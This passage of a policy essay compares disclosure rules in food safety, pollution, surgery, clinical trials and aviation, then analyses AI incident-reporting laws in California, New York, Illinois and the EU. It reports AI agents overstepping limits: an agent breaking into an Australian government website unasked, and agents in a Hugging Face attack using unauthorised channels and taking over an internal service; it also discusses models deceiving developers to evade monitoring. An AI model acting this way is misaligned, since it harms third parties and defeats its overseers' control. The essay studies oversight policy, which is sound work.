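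Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original method to southern Californian counties outside Los Angeles as if those counties had introduced grading in 1998. They found an apparent effect of about the same size. When they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of southern California, they found no evidence that the grade cards had reduced food-related admissions. These admissions had fallen by about 17% in both places, and other digestive illnesses had risen by 8% or 9% in both.

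In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their result but accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. The original claim could still hold if the Los Angeles rule had also made food safer in neighbouring counties. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a further response from the critics' side, objects that such spillovers would undermine the original study as well. It also points out that the outbreak peaked in 1994, a year before Jin and Leslie's data begin.

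The critics have the stronger case, but they haven't shown that grading has no effect. Their estimate from the longest run of data, 1993 to 2009, has a 95% range from about 14% fewer admissions to 23% more, so a 20% reduction is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. They also didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

Some cities in the county adopted the rule months late. Until then, their restaurants received the same cards but could choose whether to display them, and hygiene scores there rose almost as much. Voluntary disclosure may therefore work nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, though those restaurants may have expected the rule to reach them soon, and a county inspector had already graded them in a standard format. Customers there also seem to have been too trusting, like the receivers in the laboratory game described earlier. Revenue didn't clearly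 differ between grades, possibly because diners assumed a restaurant without a card was as clean as one with an A.

How and where people see the information also matters. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. Adding a warning for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got a warning were then less likely to get a second one.

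New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, raising its food safety budget by about 19%. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that a grade was an unreliable guide to conditions in a kitchen. It also found that grading distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

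### Factories that had to publish their pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer match for AI disclosure in one respect, because the companies supply the numbers themselves. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but it doesn't limit the releases.

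The first figures from the US Toxics Release Inventory came out in 1989. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures were published. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than other companies in the same industries. Disclosure seems to have worked through investors and journalists who read the data, without many members of the public needing to consult it.

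Reported releases of the chemicals originally covered by the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. It is unknown how much of this decline the inventory caused, because it covered the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which may have contributed.

Some of the reported fall in chemical releases may not have happened. Factories often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and they don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount. A factory that drops just below this threshold disappears from the data even though it still pollutes. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) calculated that the threshold could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies'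 reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large drops companies reported.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

Disclosure rules can also do harm. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and it later named individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons learn things from examining a patient that the data don't include.

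Publishing surgeons' death rates can reward them for turning away very sick patients. In a hypothetical example, a surgeon operates on 100 fairly healthy patients, of whom one dies, and 20 very sick patients, of whom two die. Her death rate is 3 in 120, or 2.5%. The next year, with the same mix of patients, she operates only on the 100 healthier ones, and one dies. Four of the 20 she turns away die without surgery. Total deaths rise from three to five, but her published death rate falls to 1%. She will look like a better surgeon if the state's adjustment for patients' health doesn't fully capture how sick those 20 were.

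Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found signs of this in *Is More Information Better?* (2002). They used records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. Most importantly, they followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, including those who never had surgery, because surgeons' choice of patients could not affect who was in that group.

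After the report cards, bypass surgery became more common only among healthier heart attack patients, who gained no measurable benefit. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the previous year, did worse. The share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by 0.5 points from a base of 5.5%. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis but not clearly in another.

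Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with saving lives. Dranove and colleagues got a similar result when they looked only at people who had surgery, whose death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point. They attributed the apparent drop to surgeons operating on healthier people. In a separate survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

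The report cards did help more of the sickest heart attack patients get to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. The harm to sick patients is less certain than it first appears. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that trends in the two states already differed from those elsewhere, the worse health outcomes remained but the changes in treatment disappeared, so it isn't clear that the surgeons' choices caused the outcomes. The study covers only the first few years of the report cards.

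AI developers can flatter their results more easily than surgeons can, because nobody adjusts their test scores for how hard the tests were.

### Deadlines that companies miss

Late disclosure has a close parallel in medical research. A company or university that tests a drug and publishes only the good results can mislead doctors about whether the drug works. A 2007 US law therefore requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. The government took another decade to settle exactly which trials the law covered.

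*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials that were due to report results by September 2019 under the clarified rules. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of these trials and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%. The on-time rate stopped improving in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%.

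The deadline did have some effect. The typical delay was 424 days, about two months over the limit, and sponsors rushed to submit results as their due date approached. Companies were more likely than universities and hospitals to meet the deadline, but when a company missed it, the results were more likely to stay unpublished. Sponsors with many registered trials complied far more often than those with few, perhaps because they had staff who knew the rules.

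The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each unreported trial, but by September 2019 the government had apparently fined nobody. Sponsors had still not reported 1,523 trials, so fines could in principle have exceeded $15 million a day. DeVito and colleagues thought this lack of enforcement was the likely reason for the poor compliance.

More recent counts look a little better. The US drug regulator, the FDA, found no results for 29.6% of eligible studies, as Clinical Leader (2026) reported, compared with 36% in the 2019 data. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that the FDA counted studies it considered "highly likely" to fall under the reporting law, which may be a different set from the one in the 2019 data. On 30 March 2026 the FDA messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over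 3,000 trials that seemed to lack the required results. It asked them to comply voluntarily, although Congress made reporting compulsory in 2007.

Under data breach laws, the duty to disclose starts with a breach, which is less predictable than a trial's due date and which only the company may know about. California's law, which took effect in 2003, requires organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data, and most other states copied it within a few years. Many of these laws required notice without unreasonable delay but set no deadline in days, which leaves a slow company room to argue that its delay was reasonable.

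States passed data breach disclosure laws at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could treat the laws as a natural experiment. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The reduction may have come from people cancelling their cards in time, companies improving security to avoid the embarrassment of notifying customers, or both.

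A 6% reduction is modest, but many identity thefts don't involve a breach at a company, and many people throw away the letters warning them of one. The true effect could also be larger, because people who have been warned may be more likely to notice and report a theft, which would hide part of the reduction.

### Reporting in confidence

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots about the problem, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

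The FAA, the US aviation regulator, invited pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports, warns airlines and officials about urgent dangers, and puts many of the reports in a public database.

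To encourage pilots to report mistakes, the FAA gives them limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, though it can still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

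Aviation workers have filed around two million reports, so by that measure the reporting system has been a great success. Its effect on safety is much harder to establish. Air travel became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and navigation equipment also improved, and there is no comparable group of airlines that operated without the system. The best evidence comes from particular hazards, such as a confusing chart or runway sign, that somebody fixed after a pilot reported them.

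AI developers share hospitals' fear that candour leads to lawsuits, and hospitals offer a rare test of it. From 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors, including ones the patients hadn't noticed. It apologised and offered compensation when it was at fault, but if it thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself in court.

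Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared a health system's records from before and after it adopted a program for disclosing medical errors (*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, 2010).

| University of Michigan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation, monthly rate per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
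| Lawsuits, monthly rate per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The total cost of claims fell by more than half. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period. The university also employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it could offer a settlement without persuading an outside insurer.

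A later study by Kachalia and others (2018), which did have a comparison group, found less dramatic results at four Massachusetts hospitals that introduced similar programmes. New claims and legal defence costs fell at some of the hospitals, and other outcomes showed no clear change. None of the four ended up worse off, which is the more useful finding for an organisation whose lawyers advise against disclosure.

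### When disclosure works

The best-known attempt to explain these differences is *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. They describe a cycle in which people use the disclosed information to make a decision, such as where to eat or which shares to sell, and the company notices the change in their behaviour and reduces the risk. The rule fails if any of these steps fails. People may not see the information in time or may have no alternative to choose, and a company may not notice their response or may find it cheaper to manipulate the figures than to fix the problem.

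In Los Angeles, diners could see a restaurant's hygiene grade at the door and eat elsewhere, and restaurants could see their takings fall. Heart surgery report cards worked less well because surgeons could improve their figures by avoiding difficult patients. Clinical trial results were often never made public, so doctors and patients could not act on them.

In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, written after AI companies made their promises to the Biden White House, Graham stresses how long disclosure rules take to work. The American laws of 1933 and 1934 that made companies disclose financial risks to investors left out banks and railways and set no standard format. Felix Frankfurter, then an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the requirement "a modest first installment". Accountants, auditors and rating agencies gradually came to make their living from the figures and so had reasons to defend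 them, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. On this view, a weak first law may be worth having if somebody keeps improving it.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider call mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". For it to work, lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and act on it sensibly. If each of those five steps independently went right 70% of the time, all five would go right only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Each new notice also leaves people with less attention for the others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because the rules cost the government little, offend few people, and let a legislature look active while avoiding harder choices.

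Restaurant grades used to be the awkward exception to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against disclosure. Ho and colleagues note that *Full Disclosure* treated the grades as its model of a successful policy based only on the Los Angeles evidence, and that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once cited them as a prime example of simplification. With the 20% figure in serious doubt, the optimists have lost their best example of disclosure improving health, though they can still point to the grades' effect on customers.

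The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different readers in mind. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize disclosures that expect ordinary people to make complicated decisions, like choosing the terms of a mortgage. They are probably right about those, and few people would read a system card of more than a hundred pages before opening a chatbot. But the pollution inventory seems to have worked through investors and reporters, who read long documents as part of their jobs. The best argument for detailed AI disclosure is that it equips people like these. A very simple public rating would still be useful because most other people won't read anything longer.

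### Safety and trust

Most of these studies measured safety or something close to it, such as hospital admissions, emissions, deaths after surgery or identity theft. The clinical trial studies measured only whether sponsors obeyed the law. None of the studies described here surveyed people on whether they trusted restaurants, factories or hospitals more after a disclosure rule took effect.

In Los Angeles, hygiene grades seem to have increased restaurants' total revenue rather than just moving customers from dirty restaurants to clean ones. The Transparency Policy Project reports Jin and Leslie's estimates that revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell only 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also found signs that menu prices fell and restaurant employment grew. Perhaps people ate out more because they felt more confident about restaurants in general,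 though lower prices would have had the same effect.

The fall in lawsuits at Michigan could mean that more patients believed what the hospital told them, since patients who feel lied to have an extra reason to sue. It could also mean that the hospital had already paid people what they wanted.

Both results come from cases where people received good news or compensation along with the information. Neither shows how people would react if a company promptly announced a danger it couldn't yet fix. The studies also compare disclosure with no disclosure, so they offer no direct evidence that telling people after five days preserves more trust than telling them after 97.

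### Six conditions for a disclosure rule

These cases suggest that a disclosure rule should meet six conditions. The list is a judgement based on comparing very different industries, and no study has tested the conditions together.

- Standard metrics. Diners could compare restaurants because an A was supposed to mean the same thing in every window. The measure also has to be hard to improve without reducing the danger, as the heart surgery report cards show.
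- A clear trigger. For ten years, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which clinical trials the law covered. With accidents, the rule has to say what counts as one and whose knowledge starts the clock. A threshold for small cases may be necessary, but companies can shrink on paper to fit beneath it.
- A deadline. Sponsors hurried to post trial results as their due date approached, which they had little reason to do under a duty to report "without unreasonable delay". A deadline of days suits a warning that lets people protect themselves, while a full explanation can reasonably take longer.
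- Verification. County inspectors graded the restaurants, and even they were too generous near the boundary for an A. The polluters graded themselves, and air monitors sometimes contradicted them. Someone other than the discloser needs to check at least a sample of the claims.
- A penalty. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the FDA can keep fining a sponsor every day until it posts the missing results. A large fine that nobody expects to pay has little force, and a smaller one that the regulator regularly imposes might work better.
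- Protection for those who report. Pilots report their mistakes because doing so promptly can spare them a punishment. Protection is most valuable where only the person who made the mistake knows about it.

The last two conditions conflict, since a company that expects a fine for every incident will be tempted not to look for any. The aviation system addresses this by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes, while still allowing punishment for deliberate violations. A company would need a slightly different arrangement, because it can shift blame to its employees in a way that a pilot can't. The rule could reduce the penalty for incidents the company reports on time, keep the full penalty for those it conceals, and protect employees who report what the company won't.

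## The laws and voluntary commitments that now govern AI risk disclosure

Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. European law imposes similar duties, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. But the state laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that, according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. Much of what companies must report goes to officials in confidence.

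The table compares the main rules. The state laws and the EU's AI Act are binding, and companies joined the other arrangements voluntarily.

| Rule | Who discloses | What, and to whom | Deadline for incidents | Who checks | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework and a report on each new model, to the public; incidents and risks from in-house use, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No compulsory audit | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
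| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus registration with the state | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | As in California | As in New York, plus a published audit | As in New York | Independent auditor every year from 2028 | As in New York |
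| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Framework, model reports and serious incidents, mostly to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| OECD's Hiroshima framework | Any developer that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire, to the public | None | Nobody | No penalty |
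| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Framework, to the public | None | Nobody | No penalty |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Promises of internal controls and audits | None that binds | Outside auditor | No legal penalty |

### What California requires

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

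Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Since the law requires only summaries, a company could probably publish much less than OpenAI and Anthropic do now and still comply.

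The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would fall outside this definition, so its developer wouldn't have to mention that danger in the report.

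SB 53 requires a company to publish a report once it makes a model available to others. For models used only in-house, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records act. Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI consider some unreleased models too dangerous to release. If such models exist, SB 53 gives the public no right to a report on them.

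SB 53 improves on the voluntary system in several ways. A large developer must both publish and follow its own framework. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, which investigators could later use to check whether the redactions were justified.

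Employee protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. These provisions don't protect the unnamed OpenAI employees for telling Reuters about the German wiki.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a fine, and only a large developer can be fined. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report critical safety incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. The fine might still matter to a company that committed many violations or feared the publicity.

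### What New York and Illinois add

New York first passed a rather different law in 2025, then replaced it with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which copies most of California's SB 53 word for word. But while SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each risk management task, the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the task. A New York regulator could use that wording to challenge a framework full of phrases like "may consider".

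New York also shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by waiting until it is certain. OpenAI's practice, as Lehane describes it, is to contact those affected once the company is "confident", which might not satisfy this test.

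The wording doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so it is unclear whether warnings that staff see but leaders don't, like those at OpenAI in May, would start the reporting period. The law makes early reporting less risky by letting the developer amend its report as it learns more.

New York will run its disclosure system through a new office in its financial regulator. Large developers have to register, name their main owners and provide three contacts, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. They also pay the office's costs, so its budget depends less on the state legislature than an ordinary agency's does. This funding doesn't guarantee enforcement, but it removes the common excuse that there isn't enough money to enforce the law.

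Illinois goes furthest on verification. It is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so it could not have been a response to the breakouts that dominated the summer's news.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year starting in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

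Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe any material deviations from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and explain what information the auditor reviewed. The last requirement would help readers notice a restricted investigation, like the one OpenAI allowed Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to carry out.

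The compulsory audit tests whether a developer complies with the part of the law on frameworks and transparency, not whether its models are safe. A developer could pass by following an undemanding framework. The audit also excludes the section on incident reports. The auditor would examine whether the company followed its own plan for identifying and responding to incidents, but might never check whether it had reported every incident on time.

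All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests and publish only anonymised annual summaries. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois' by January 2029. The public might not learn of a serious incident in Illinois in early 2027 for almost two years if neither the company nor officials disclosed it. The government learns of incidents sooner under the faster deadlines, but the public doesn't necessarily.

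### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Union's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* requires these reports only "without undue delay", and similar wording in American data breach laws left companies room to argue.

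A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the duties more specific. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the act and show in another way that it does.

The code sets different deadlines for different incidents, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

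- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, such as harm to people's health or property

After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company can report what it knows on the fifth day and correct it later, which answers OpenAI's argument for finishing an investigation before telling anyone. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should also make lawyers less afraid of reporting early.

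The definition of a serious incident is less clear. The act's general definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta write that this definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has said in non-binding guidelines that cybersecurity breaches count.

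The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle the matter either. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the guidance applies only to AI systems used for high-risk purposes, which fall under a separate article. However, an introductory passage in the act covers serious incidents that result from the "development or use" of a model, so a company would struggle to exclude a breakout on the grounds that it happened in a test.

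Under the EU code, developers give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, but publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 is stronger on public disclosure because it always requires a large developer to publish something about risk when it releases a new model. The EU can impose larger fines. Three per cent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

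### Promises that companies can rewrite

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, test their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

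Because companies answer the same questions, readers can compare them more easily than they often can with system cards. But the answers mostly describe general policies rather than particular models or events, and the OECD doesn't verify them. A developer could truthfully describe a good procedure for reporting incidents and still take three months to report an incident.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks that state the level at which they would find a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company sets the level itself, and governments have no power to punish a company that ignores it.

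A company can also revise its voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also promised more disclosure, in the form of regular risk reports.

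Anthropic's reasoning is plausible. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most dangerous models may come from the rivals. But anyone who had trusted Anthropic because of its old pledge now had less reason to, and the company didn't need anyone's permission to withdraw the pledge.

SB 53 had been in force for less than two months by then. The law requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company rewrite it. A large developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need California's approval or have to convince the state that the change is justified.

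The 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing a changed framework create another gap. As the law is worded, a company could weaken its framework on the first day of a month, release a model under the weaker rules on the second, and publish the new framework at the end of the month. It would still have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, summarising how it had followed its framework. A careful reader might notice a discrepancy, but would have only the old framework to compare the report with.

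Binding companies to their own frameworks may also encourage them to write vague ones. A company risks a fine for breaking a precise promise, so it has a reason to promise only to take steps "as appropriate", which exposes it to very little risk. SaferAI found many such phrases before the law took effect. A minimum standard written by someone other than the companies would deal with this, but the state laws mostly don't contain one.

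The latest voluntary arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits, which the Associated Press reported include an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. External audits could still be valuable, especially if the auditors publish their findings. Illinois law requires companies to give auditors the records they need and forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the result, but no law imposes these requirements on audits under the accord.

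### Which law covered the Medicare breach?

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics website is a good test of these rules because its dates are well documented and the delay caused a diplomatic row. OpenAI's agent broke in on 19 June 2026. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and OpenAI warned the Australian agency on 10 September.

SB 53 was already in force. A critical safety incident under that law has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

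1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury. Nobody took OpenAI's weights in this case.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The breached website held aggregate statistics, and the known damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt.
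4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking into someone else's website isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI, and the known facts don't show that the agent did so.

The breach therefore probably wasn't reportable in California. The fourth description comes closest to covering breakouts in general, since it doesn't require anyone to get hurt. A lawyer could make a better case that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, because the agents communicated through channels OpenAI hadn't authorised and took control of one of its internal services. The lawyer would still have to show deception and an increased risk of catastrophe.

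New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California, so their laws would not have helped even if they had been in force. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's four descriptions almost exactly.

New York's original law might have covered the breach. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a broader category of "safety incident", which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". OpenAI's agent broke into a government website without being asked to. The incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that access to some health statistics did not, but it would have had to consider whether the breach qualified. The legislature repealed this definition before the law took effect.

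It is less clear whether European law required OpenAI to report the breach. The breach caused no death and didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, so it doesn't clearly fit the act's own definition. It might qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice that OpenAI signed. However, the act addresses systemic risks "at Union level", and the victim was in Australia. OpenAI could reasonably doubt that it had a duty to report, though an agent that hacks an Australian government website could presumably hack a European one.

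General data breach laws don't fill the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that all 50 American states require companies to notify people about breaches of certain personal information. Australian law has a similar requirement. The Australian government said the agent hadn't accessed personal information, so these laws didn't apply. They also normally place the duty on the organisation that held the data, which in this case was the victim.

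Once a public company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors, securities law requires it to disclose the incident within four business days. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in August.

The table shows how soon OpenAI would have had to report if each law had applied, counting from 12 August.

| Law | Did it apply? | Deadline if it had | Who would have heard |
|---|---|---|---|
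| SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | 15 August | New York's financial regulator |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No, not yet in force | 15 August | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and code | Doubtful | 17 August, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
| Breach notification laws | No personal data known to be involved | Varies | People affected, and some regulators |
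| US securities rule | No, OpenAI wasn't listed | Four business days after finding it material | Investors |

None of these AI laws would have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia, the agency whose website it had breached. Under each law, the company reports to that law's own regulator, and the regulator is relied on to pass the report on. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. New York's office may share reports it receives with "other governmental entities", which might include Australian agencies.

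This omission is hard to defend on safety grounds. The owner of a breached website, unlike an emergency office in Sacramento, can fix the flaw or change the site's passwords. A rule requiring the developer to warn the victim within a few days would have been more likely to shorten the Medicare delay than any of the deadlines in the table.

Criminal law is no substitute for disclosure rules. Fischer and Presta point out that America's main law against hacking requires proof that the attacker intended to access a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who had that intention when an AI agent acted by itself. Merken and Scarcella suggest that prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed an agent's misconduct. But such a case would punish the breach, not OpenAI's 29-day delay in reporting it.

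### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its "High" level for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

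OpenAI disagreed. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

The complaint remains an allegation, and OpenAI's reading may be right. But a rule is awkward to enforce when the accused company wrote it. OpenAI knows best what it meant, and it can revise the text to match. A court would have to decide whether to hold the company to what the framework appeared to promise or to what the company meant.

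In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which asked for more information. Accounts have differed on whether the office then opened a formal investigation. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, say that it judged the disclosure insufficient and did open one. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack, and it may first have to show that the attack was a serious incident. Still, the AI Office received a report and could demand a better one, which is more than any American regulator is known to have achieved through an AI law.

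On 30 September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, was also conducting an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act without an AI law. According to Merken and Scarcella, it could pursue a company for an unfair or deceptive practice if the company concealed known dangers or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The investigation doesn't mean that any of these companies did so.

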